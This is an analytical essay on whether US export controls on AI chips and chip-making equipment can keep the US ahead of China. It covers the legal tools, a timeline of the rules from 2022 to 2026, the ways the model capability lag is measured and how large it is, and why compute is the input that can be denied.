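# Can Denying Rival States Access to AI Technology Preserve a Lead?

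## What access denial means in AI, and the argument for it

Access denial is the practice by which one state (the denying state) keeps a rival (the target state) from a technology it needs, through export controls, refusals to sell or limits on use. In artificial intelligence (AI), the main case is US policy towards China. Since October 2022, the US government has restricted the sale to China of the fastest AI chips and the machines that make them, and it has widened the restrictions several times. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), written for Congress, gives two purposes for the restrictions: to sustain the American lead in chips, computing and AI applications, and to slow China's development of competitive capabilities.

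### What goes into an AI system, and who controls it

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a computer adjusts little by little as it works through text, images or other data, in a process called training. Both training a model and running it for users consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. This work runs on chips, which GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, describes as generally smaller than a postage stamp, with billions of components that store, move and process data. The chips that matter most for AI are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first built for video games. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), GPUs suit AI better than general-purpose processors because they carry out many multiplications at the same time.

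The numbers have to reach the processor before it can multiply them. High-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor, supplies them over a very wide channel, and it has become a bottleneck of its own. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips at 16-bit arithmetic doubled about every 1.4 years, while the size and bandwidth of their memory doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years.

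American firms dominate chip design. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* puts Nvidia's share of the world's AI computing capacity at 67 per cent in late 2025, Google's at 18 and Amazon's at 11. These shares are based on who designed the chips, not who owns or uses them, so an Nvidia chip in a Chinese data centre counts towards Nvidia's 67 per cent. Outside foundries, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, make Nvidia's chips, and the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory.

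Foundries in turn depend on a handful of machine-makers: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands. American Action Forum reports that the United States accounts for 41 per cent of the value added in this equipment, and Europe and Japan for 24 per cent each. Some machines have no substitute, such as ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography tools, which use light to print the finest circuit patterns. The Dutch government blocks their export to China. *Balancing the Ledger*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says this should in principle rule out Chinese production of the two most advanced generations of chips. Analysts call such a stage a chokepoint because so few suppliers run it that they can cut others off.

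AI chips run in data centres, whose largest operators are Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. A customer in another country can rent the chips over a network without importing any, which is called remote access. A trained model is even easier to move because it is a file. A company can keep the file on its own servers and sell only the model's answers, but once it publishes the model as open-weight, anyone can download and run it, and no government can withhold it again.

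Know-how and people are the hardest inputs to restrict. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) reports 1,320 applications for licences for such releases in 2019, about 44 per cent of them for Chinese nationals. But the Congressional Research Service points out that open-source technology, joint research and the training of Chinese staff remain largely open to China. China also has plenty of data, manufacturing capacity and skilled people of its own. Compute, the processing power used to train models, run experiments and serve users, is one of the few inputs it has to get from others.

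### Containment, sanctions and decoupling

Containment is a broader strategy of limiting a rival's relative power, and access denial is one means to it. The two developed together in the United States. Fergusson and colleagues write that Congress passed the Export Control Act of 1949 while officials were working out how to contain the Soviet Union, and that the United States and its allies set up a committee, CoCom, the same year to coordinate their embargo lists. But export controls do not always serve containment, or even target a rival. In the first years after the Second World War, Congress kept them mainly to stop foreign demand from raising American prices.

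Sanctions, which the Treasury runs in the United States, usually punish conduct or press a government to change it. They can cover almost all commerce with a country, as the American sanctions against Cuba do. Access denial is based on what the target could do with a particular technology, so good behaviour in some other field is no reason to end it.

Decoupling means cutting economic ties in general. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, rejected it in October 2024 and called a return to the near-absence of trade in the Cold War a mistake, according to Medill on the Hill's *Sullivan reiterates de-risking instead of decoupling Chinese trade, underscores export controls* (2024). Trade figures support the distinction between decoupling and export controls. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* estimates that goods on the US control list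 made up 18.1 per cent of American exports to China in 2020, and that only 2.1 per cent of those goods by value needed a licence. In 2024, two years into the chip controls, American firms still shipped $4.2 billion of chip-making equipment directly to China, down from $6.8 billion in 2021.

### The four legal tools

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the President to regulate exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these controls and has four main tools.

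The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled goods, each with a classification number and technical limits. A firm that wants to send a listed item to a restricted destination must apply for a licence, and the Departments of State, Defense and Energy may also review the application. For AI chips the central measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of 16,000. With any such limit, engineers know what to design around. After BIS restricted two of Nvidia's chips in October 2022, the company made versions for China in which the link between chips ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, and it could legally sell them for another year.

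BIS also controls who can receive goods. Its Entity List names firms, including the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, and requires a licence to supply them with specified goods. But a listed firm can transfer businesses and staff to an unlisted one. Huawei sold its Honor smartphone brand to a Chinese state-backed consortium in November 2020 and reportedly moved some research teams with it. BIS never listed Honor, which went back to buying American technology. A rule can avoid this problem by describing the users it covers instead of naming them. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, even when the buyer operates elsewhere.

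Controls on uses can cover goods that are not on any list. They require an exporter to get a licence if it knows the item will be used for a forbidden purpose. The United States developed these "catch-all" controls around 1990 against chemical, biological and missile programmes. In October 2022 BIS applied the method to supercomputers and advanced chip production in China, as Converge Digest's *Summary of New US Multilateral Controls* sets out. Because the rule depends on what the exporter knows, a seller with no sign of the true purpose has not broken it.

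The foreign direct product rule extends American jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. If a Taiwanese foundry etches a chip on a Californian machine for a customer in Shenzhen, it may need an American licence to deliver the chip, even though the chip never enters the United States. BIS applied the rule to Huawei's suppliers in 2020 and to advanced computing in general in 2022. The rule reaches so widely because all high-end chips have some connection to the United States, according to the legal note *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*.

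### The controls from October 2022 to November 2026

The policy has moved in both directions.

- October 2022: BIS listed advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment, restricted their use in Chinese supercomputers and chip plants, and widened the foreign direct product rule to match.
- 2023: Washington agreed terms with Japan and the Netherlands on chip-making machines, and in October BIS adopted new thresholds, TPP among them, that caught the chips Nvidia had altered for China.
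- December 2024: BIS added high-bandwidth memory and more types of machine, and put 140 more Chinese and China-linked firms on the Entity List, in what CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* calls a "bombshell".
- January 2025: The AI Diffusion Rule set up worldwide licensing of advanced chips, with free access for 18 partner countries, computing quotas for most others and a presumption of denial for China, Russia and North Korea, and it put the weights of the most advanced closed models under control for the first time.
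- May 2025: The Trump administration told its officials not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which it called, in words that Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes, "overly complex, overly bureaucratic".
- January 2026: BIS replaced its presumption of denial for certain chips bound for China, among them Nvidia's H200, with case-by-case review, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).
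- November 2026: BIS formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, in the same document that restricted remote access by Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026).

For eighteen months, the AI Diffusion Rule remained law while officials were under orders not to enforce it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the order not to enforce it was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Anyone measuring the effect of the controls has to establish which ones were in force and whether officials were enforcing them.

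### What a denying state may want

American officials and commentators have described at least five aims for denying a rival access to AI technology. The most ambitious is to shut the rival out. *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes the October 2022 rules as designed to "freeze" China's advanced chip production and supercomputing. A more modest aim is delay. American Action Forum advises policymakers to treat controls as a way to slow China's progress, not stop it.

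A state may also try to hold a fixed distance or ratio. This was roughly American policy until September 2022, when National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan abandoned what he called a "sliding scale", under which it was enough to stay a couple of generations ahead (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies*). With chip speeds doubling about every 1.4 years, a rival three years behind has chips a little over four times slower, and the ratio stays the same as both sides advance. Sullivan wanted "as large of a lead as possible" instead of a fixed lead (quoted in full context in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*). This is an odd target, because no lead could ever count as enough. In January 2026, BIS returned to a ratio when it capped shipments of each newly licensable product to China at half the volume sold in the United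 States.

A state that wants to keep a rival dependent allows controlled sales instead of banning them, offering technology a step behind the best so that the rival keeps buying and has less reason to build its own. Finally, a state can trade a control away for concessions. In May 2025 BIS told makers of chip-design software that they needed licences for sales to China, then dropped the requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms. That November it suspended for a year its new Affiliates Rule, which had extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms. International Trade Insights (2025) reports that the suspension was an American commitment in a trade deal, and Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* links it to China's suspension of its own curbs on rare earths.

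The same result can be a success by one of these standards and a failure by another. The software controls lasted only weeks and can hardly have slowed Chinese chip design, but they helped restart the supply of magnets. Suppose, hypothetically, that the target's best models reach a given level of capability twelve months after the leader's. This delay is the lag. Without controls it would have been six months (the counterfactual lag), so the effect of denial is six months. That is a success for a government that wanted delay but a failure for one that wanted to shut the rival out. If the target's firms responded to the shortage by building their own chip industry, a government that wanted to keep the target dependent is further from its goal than when it started.

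Ratios can mislead in a similar way. Suppose the leader's compute grows from 10 units to 1,000 while the rival's grows from 1 to 100. The leader has ten times as much compute as the rival throughout, but the rival finishes with ten times what the leader had at the start, and with every capability that 100 units make possible.

### Why the controls fall on civilian AI

American officials usually defend the controls on military grounds. In 2024 Sullivan objected to selling advanced technology to countries that could use it to gain a military advantage. The goods themselves are not military. The same chips run the same calculations to train a model that reads mammograms or one that picks out targets, and a weapons programme may even start from a hospital's model. In a 2024 rule on data centres, BIS called AI a "quintessential dual-use technology" and listed healthcare, education and food among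 the areas it benefits.

It is hard to sell to civilian buyers in China without also supplying the military. The Chinese government pursues what it calls military-civil fusion, the deliberate use of commercial advances for military ends, and often requires foreign firms in strategic sectors to work with a state-linked partner. US licensing officers can check who signs a purchase order, but they have little means of finding out what the chips are used for years later. Before May 2020, BIS tried to make roughly this distinction between civilian and military buyers by waiving licence requirements for some sensitive goods if the buyer in China was civilian. The January 2026 rule revived this approach, with conditions on military use and on who may use the chips remotely.

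A control strict enough to keep chips from the Chinese military also keeps them from Chinese drug companies, banks and universities. Some supporters welcome this. Morrison Foerster describes the controls as part of an effort to limit the compute available to Chinese companies for frontier AI, for both "military and civilian purposes". But the military case for denial could succeed even if a civilian lead were worth nothing, so it doesn't show that a civilian lead is worth having.

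### The argument in five premises

McGuire (2025), who worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department, told a congressional subcommittee that controls on chips and chip-making equipment are critical to American leadership in AI. The argument that denial can preserve a civilian lead has five premises, all of which must hold. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 per cent. That is only a rough guide, because the premises are not independent and most of them can be partly true.

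1. Progress in AI needs an input that the denying state controls. The United States and a small number of democratic allies are the sole producers of advanced chips and of many inputs to them, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has put it. The allies matter here. Washington cannot close the lithography chokepoint without the Dutch, and allied governments have not always matched its rules.

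2. The denying state can keep the input out. This asks a good deal of the enforcers. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that chip controls presuppose an ability to check how buyers use the goods after the sale, to spot diversion (the movement of goods to a forbidden user after a sale that looked lawful) through third countries, and to stop restricted firms from renting equivalent chips or combining weaker ones. The controls themselves supply none of these abilities.

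3. The target cannot replace the input, or do without it, in time. Critics raised the main objection as soon as the controls began, and CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* sets it out. Chinese chip designers had been unable to win customers from Nvidia, and without customers they could not reach the scale needed to compete; a ban on Nvidia's best chips hands them the customers. How long "in time" is depends on the aim. To shut a rival out, the shortage must last indefinitely, whereas a government content with delay needs it to last only as long as the delay is useful.

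4. The lead matters in civilian fields. A few months' advantage in models might bring lasting gains in commerce, science, medicine and industry, or competitors might copy the products before the advantage earned much. Nothing in the first three premises settles this, because they concern only whether the target falls behind.

5. The lead is worth more than it costs, and more than the alternatives would yield. The costs include lost sales, the expense of compliance and whatever the target does in return, and American firms and their allies bear part of them. The comparison with alternatives is a separate test. Even a policy whose benefits exceed its costs is the wrong one if selling under conditions, monitoring or an agreement with the rival would do better.

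## How to measure a lead, and how large it is now

Estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models from a few weeks to eighteen months behind the best American ones. Much of that spread arises because analysts use different units and tests and disagree about which models to count. Even a perfect measurement of the lag would not show how much of it the export controls caused.

### Months, points and percentages

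In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) distinguishes two kinds of lag. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader first had a model as good as the follower's current best. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to match the leader's current best. Published figures are usually backward-looking, because estimating the forward-looking lag requires forecasting how fast the follower will improve.

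Looking backward still takes some judgement, because laboratories release models weeks or months apart and two models rarely have the same score. An analyst can match the follower's model with the American model that scores just above or just below it, or draw smooth lines through both countries' results and measure the distance between them.

A gap in index points requires a way to turn many tests into one score. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's evaluator of AI models, borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and assumes that the chance *p* of a right answer depends only on the model's ability θ and the task's difficulty δ:

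p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the right and wrong answers. Under this formula, a given gap in ability between two models means the same ratio of odds on every task, easy or hard. On the scale NIST (2026), CAISI's parent agency, uses for its charts, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. The research institute Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) on the same idea, and also estimates how sharply scores on each test rise with ability. A single score can hide a model's weakness in one field if it is strong in others, and a gap in points doesn't show how long the follower needs to catch up.

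The percentage gap between the two leading scores on a leaderboard is the least informative of the three measures, because it has to shrink as both models approach full marks, even if one still makes four times as many mistakes as the other. In CAISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 99 per cent on a mathematics contest and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96, a gap of 3 points. On a set of abstract puzzles they scored 79 and 46, a gap of 33 points. Yet GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were about four times as good as DeepSeek's in both cases (99 to 1 against 24 to 1 in mathematics, 3.8 to 1 against 0.85 to 1 on the puzzles).

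Percentages mean even less for ratings, which have no natural zero. CAISI rates GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, which is 37 per cent lower. Adding 1,000 to every rating would not change the models or their odds, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's rating would then be only 20 per cent lower.

All three measures normally leave out models that a laboratory keeps to itself. Anthropic's staff had a version of the company's Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, and Anthropic launched Fable 5, a public model of about the same strength, on 9 June. Dating that level of capability from Fable 5 therefore understates the American lead by up to three and a half months. Adding those months to every estimate would be wrong, though, because Chinese laboratories may also hold models back.

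### The measurements

Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has come from the United States. It also compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) each run their own tests, though AISI's comparison covers only cyber skills. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) reports the two percentage gaps, which come from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index and the market analysts Bloomberg Intelligence. scaling01 calculated a lag on two indexes for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) reports an estimate by Liang, DeepSeek's founder.

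| Source | Comparison | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and US models, ECI | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models, ECI | Since January 2026 | 4 months and 8 points on average |
| Stanford, in China Daily | Top US and Chinese models | March 2026 | 2.7 per cent |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, nine tests | April 2026 | About 8 months |
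| AISI | GLM-5.2, from China's Z.ai, and US models, cyber tasks | June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 and US models, Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | About 1.5 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 and US models, ECI | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Liang, in Li | Chinese and US AI in general | July 2026 | 6 to 18 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily | Top US and Chinese models | Early 2026, May, September | 15, then 9, then 3 per cent |

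Epoch AI's average lag of four months covers a shorter period than its average of seven months, includes open-weight models from any country, and leaves out China's closed models. The two averages therefore do not show that the Chinese lag fell from seven months to four.

CAISI's other assessments also put DeepSeek's earlier models and other Chinese models behind the best American ones. In November 2025 it called Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, but still behind the American frontier. CAISI (2026) reached the same conclusion about GLM-5.2, which it judged to be probably the best open-weight model at its release.

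### Why the figures disagree

The measured size of the lead depends heavily on the choice of tests. In the same week, the analyst scaling01 found Kimi K3 about six weeks behind on the index from Artificial Analysis, a model-testing company, and about five months behind on the ECI. Short coding problems and tasks in which the model acts as an agent make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index, which scaling01 thinks measures everyday usefulness more than general ability. The ECI estimate also included FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics on which Kimi K3 did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

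Whether Chinese models are on course to catch up with American ones depends on the index. If scaling01's trend lines hold, Chinese models will overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 but will never catch up on the ECI.

Developers also choose tests that suit them. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models that were two months old. CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI's figure deserves more trust here because CAISI committed to a set of tests before seeing the results. Two of those tests use tasks that are not public, so developers have less chance to train on the answers. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's results to check that it was running the model properly.

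But the eight-month estimate depends on CAISI's weighting, which counted cyber, software, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics equally. Cyber and abstract reasoning had only one test each, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro did badly on both. Those two tests and a private software test make up half the overall result and show the three widest gaps between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5. V4 Pro beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6, then about two months old, on all three mathematics tests and one of the two science tests, though the mathematics scores are so close to full marks that they barely separate the models. Someone who wants a model for laboratory work rather than cyber exploits could reasonably put the lag well below eight months.

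CAISI, like BIS, belongs to the Commerce Department, which has an interest in showing that the American lead survives. DeepSeek has the opposite interest. But CAISI published its individual scores, so anyone can weight them differently.

Evidence of a gap is most consistent in cyber skills. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months in earlier open-weight models and four to seven months in GLM-5.2. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a joint AISI and CAISI test of Kimi K3 fits the pattern of Chinese open-weight models improving but remaining well behind.

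The percentage gaps are hard to reconcile even with each other. Stanford's figure was 2.7 per cent in March, and Bloomberg Intelligence's was 9 per cent in May. Stanford called the gap "effectively closed" while Epoch AI and CAISI were still finding lags of several months. Both findings can be true of the same models, because a gap of a few per cent on a leaderboard may take months to close.

The measured lead also depends on when it is measured. In late July, days after Moonshot and Alibaba released new models, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. A backward-looking lag is shortest just after such releases and lengthens with each month that passes without a better Chinese model.

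None of these comparisons includes price. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar strength, on five of seven tests. Buyers may care more about price than about who leads, which is one reason to look at adoption as well as capability.

### Turning points into months

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the frontier had risen by about 14 ECI points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the average gap of 8 points between open-weight models and the frontier corresponds to a lag of about seven months. However, Epoch AI reports a lag of four months for the same models.

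The two figures agree if the frontier has lately been rising faster than its long-run average. A gain of 8 points in four months is a rate of 24 points a year, and Epoch AI's scores show that the frontier rose that fast for a while. The best American models scored about 150 in mid-November 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 on 18 November, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.7 on 5 March 2026, so the frontier gained nearly 8 points from mid-November in less than four months. If a Chinese laboratory had released a model scoring 151 on that day in March, it would have been 6.7 points behind. That gap converts to almost six months at the average rate, but American models had passed 151 only three and a half months earlier.

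The two numbers also measure different things. The leader reached the follower's present level four months ago (the backward-looking lag), and the follower will need seven months to reach the leader's present level if it climbs at 14 points a year (the forward-looking lag). After a burst of American progress, the forward-looking lag is longer. For Kimi K3, scaling01 found a backward-looking lag of about five months, but expected Chinese models to need about eleven months from April 2026 to match Mythos Preview, or just under nine if the fastest Chinese laboratories kept up their pace.

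A small difference in score can greatly change the lag calculated for a single model. In April 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 149.9 on the ECI and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6. The first American model to reach GLM-5.1's score was GPT-5, in August 2025, which makes the lag eight months. Kimi K2.6 scored slightly above GPT-5, so the first American model to match it was Gemini 3 Pro, which makes the lag five months. The two lags differ by three months because of a 1.7-point difference in score, while Epoch AI's margin of error for each model is about ten points wide. Both lags are also longer than Epoch AI's average of four months, which must therefore include later models or allow looser matches. A range of roughly four to eight months makes more sense than any single number.

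### The forecasts of November 2026

The newest estimates come from inside Chinese companies. According to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026), DeepSeek's researchers estimated in October 2026 that they were three to six months behind the American frontier and could fall nine months behind if they could no longer use distillation at all. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The newspaper does not say how it learned of the estimate. The nine-month figure soon appeared in headlines about export controls, including that of Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. But American companies are trying to block distillation with their own safeguards, which would work the same way even if all chips could be exported freely.

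The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with Moonshot who expect the time between the company's major releases to double, from six months to a year or more, if it loses all the computing it rents abroad. If each new model still started equally far behind the frontier, doubling the interval to a year would add three months to Moonshot's average lag and six to its longest. For example, suppose that each model starts four months behind and falls another month behind every month until the next one replaces it. With a release every six months, the lag runs from four months to ten and averages seven. With a release every twelve months, it runs from four to sixteen and averages ten. The change would be smaller for China as a whole, because other laboratories release models in between.

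Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but did not, so this delay is observed rather than forecast. One person familiar with the matter told reporters that safeguards against distillation partly caused the delay, and that the new American rule on remote access could push the release into 2027. The rule took effect only on 19 November, so it can explain little of the delay that had built up by then.

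### From the lag to the effect of denial

Nobody can observe the lag that would exist without the controls, but we can put an upper limit on their effect. Unless Chinese laboratories would otherwise have overtaken American ones, the effect cannot be larger than the observed lag. By the averages of Epoch AI and CAISI, then, four years of controls have added at most seven or eight months to the lag in released models. The effect could be close to zero if China would have trailed by as much anyway, or negative if scarcity led Chinese engineers to adopt methods they would otherwise have neglected.

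The obvious way to estimate what the lag would have been without the controls is to look at the lag before October 2022. Chow reports that some experts at the time put the American lead at three years or more. Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek emerged and has been two to three months behind since. These figures are impressions, and the multi-year ones look too high for the later part of the period before DeepSeek emerged, since the longest lag Epoch AI has found since 2023 is 14 months. Still, in every account the lag fell while the controls were in force.

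The fall in the lag is awkward for supporters of denial, but it does not refute them, because without the controls the lag might have fallen faster, or China might have taken the lead. The date of the first controls is also a poor baseline, because OpenAI released ChatGPT within weeks of it. That release established a clear American lead and showed every laboratory in the world what to build. The fall does show that other factors have changed the lag more than the controls have, so comparing the lag before and after the controls cannot isolate their effect.

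The best direct evidence that the controls matter comes from the heads of Chinese laboratories. Liang attributes China's lag mainly to limited computing power, not a lack of talent. He knows what his researchers could do with more chips, and he gains little by admitting that his products are behind. But it is more comfortable for a founder to blame a shortage than his own staff, and doing so strengthens a request for more chips or state support. His statement also concerns computing power in general, which Chinese firms would probably have less of than American ones even under free trade.

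Lack of money is one reason why. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a small fraction of the price of a frontier data centre. That limit has loosened quickly. Z.ai was worth $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and $65 billion by July. As Chinese laboratories get richer, we can attribute more of their remaining shortage to the controls.

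Other Chinese experts see weaknesses that chips alone would not fix. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, told China Daily that China has to catch up in the basic architecture of AI as well as in high-end chips, and needs more breakthroughs of its own. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a state telecommunications research academy, said that Chinese chips often run on different software systems, so developers lose time adapting their models. Denial partly causes this last problem, since fewer developers would use those chips if they could buy Nvidia's.

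Distillation also complicates the attribution, but by shortening the lag. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic blames distillation for how quickly Chinese rivals are catching up. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation in September 2026, and that China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless". It also quotes an analyst who credits the progress to efficient algorithms that Chinese laboratories developed because they were short of compute. American companies have a commercial reason to blame distillation. DeepSeek's internal estimate is stronger evidence, because it implies that distillation is worth three to six months to a company that officially has nothing to gain from saying so.

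tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic compute, talent and data, and a part that derives from the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and other routes. They want to know what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down, but the division also helps with the counterfactual. A laboratory that learns from the leader's answers has to wait until the leader's model exists. More chips would let it copy sooner, and would not by themselves put it in front. The more Chinese progress depends on distillation, the less likely it is that the lag would have been zero without the controls.

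The November 2026 rule may give researchers a better test than anything in the previous four years, because it affects companies unequally. Moonshot trains its models on computing rented abroad, while Z.ai has begun to use its own data centre with Chinese chips, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. If rented chips matter as much as Moonshot's staff expect, the company should lose ground to Z.ai during 2027, and the difference between them would roughly indicate the rule's effect. The comparison will be imperfect because safeguards against distillation tightened at about the same time and slowed both companies, and because Moonshot is already looking for capacity in Europe and learning from Google's and Meta's models instead.

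## Why computing power is the input denied, and how much delay a shortage causes

We can estimate the effect of the controls from how much less computing power China has than the United States and how long a follower takes to grow out of a shortage that size, rather than from measured lags. This approach assumes the first premise of the argument for denial, that progress in AI needs an input the denying state controls.

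### What makes an input deniable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons why governments can control compute more easily than data, algorithms or trained models. Large AI projects are hard to hide because they need thousands of chips in data centres that use a lot of power. Chips are physical objects, so sellers can withhold them. Compute can be measured by counting chips and adding up their speeds. Finally, a few firms dominate several steps of chip production.

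The quantity a rival needs also matters, because it determines how much harm a leak does. A rival needs only one copy of an algorithm or a file of model weights, so denial fails after a single leak. But training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, according to Epoch AI, so smuggling in 500 makes little difference.

| Input | Few suppliers? | Hard to copy? | Large quantity necessary? | Traceable after sale? |
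|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: big data centres, but not single crates |
| Chip-making machines | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Data | No | No | Yes | No |
| Algorithms | No | No | No | No |
| Talent | No | Yes, training takes years | No | Partly, through visas and licences |

On this rough scoring, chipmaking machines are at least as easy to withhold as chips. A chip plant doesn't need many of them, but they are hard to hide, and their owner depends on the maker for parts and servicing. In *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to a Senate committee, Feith (2026) called the control on Dutch lithography tools the clearest example of one that has worked. He also complained that Dutch and Japanese firms still sell China other tools, parts and servicing.

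Data and algorithms are hard to deny to a rival by nearly every measure, and China already has plenty of skilled people. The Next Web (2026) reports that Chinese entities filed 69.7 per cent of the world's AI patents. However, patents are a poor guide to research quality, and Time reports that the United States still has the larger share of top talent.

The input also has to be one that the target is short of. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, divide AI into eight layers, from raw materials to applications. They judge that the "G7+" countries dominate chips and cloud computing, that China dominates raw materials and leads in energy, and that the two sides are level in models. China has the electricity to run any extra chips, so it could use them quickly. According to Feith, leaders of Alibaba and Tencent, like DeepSeek's Liang, have publicly described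 chips as the main limit on their ambitions. So the first premise holds for compute, as long as America's allies cooperate.

### Chokepoints, and what a state can do with one

The reasons so few firms make these goods are mainly commercial. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how ordinary business decisions produce networks with a few very well-connected hubs. Newcomers tend to join the hub that others already use, big hubs have lower costs, and they gain expertise faster because more work passes through them. Nobody builds such a network to coerce anyone, but a state with legal authority over a hub can use it to collect information on everyone who passes through it (Farrell and Newman's "panopticon effect") or to cut off a rival (their "chokepoint effect").

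To deny a rival access, a state needs both legal authority and domestic institutions that can give the order. When the United States and its allies agreed, they could monitor the messaging system that banks use for international transfers and also exclude others from it. On the internet, the United States could collect information from American companies without anyone's permission, but it had no institutions for making them cut off whole countries.

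AI chips fit the chokepoint half of this account better than the panopticon half. A bank sends a new message for every transfer, so whoever controls the messaging hub can read each message and block later ones. Nvidia sells a chip only once, and officials can rarely see how the buyer uses it afterwards. Rented computing is closer to banking, since the customer relies on the provider's machines every day.

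*How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman, 2026) sets a stricter standard for a chokepoint. One country or a group of close allies must have a near-monopoly, the target must have no short-term substitute, and a cut-off must hurt the target far more than the state that imposes it. Medical masks did not meet this standard. The United States imported about three-quarters of its supply from China in January 2020, but within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks.

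Chips clearly meet the condition of near-monopoly, since the three largest designers are all American. Whether China can find a substitute depends on its own chip industry. It is less certain that a cut-off hurts China far more than the United States, because China can retaliate by restricting rare earths, about 90 per cent of which it refines. Exports of rare earths and their magnets earned China some $3.4 billion in 2024, while Fishman cites an estimate that losing 30 per cent of the American supply of just one, neodymium, would cost the United States more than $600 billion.

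Fishman also advises against tightening restrictions in small steps, because the target adapts after each one. The United States has tightened its chip restrictions this way since 2022.

### How compute becomes capability

AI developers use compute to train models, run experiments and serve users. Only training produces a new model directly, but experiments yield methods that make later computing more productive, and paying customers fund the next data centre.

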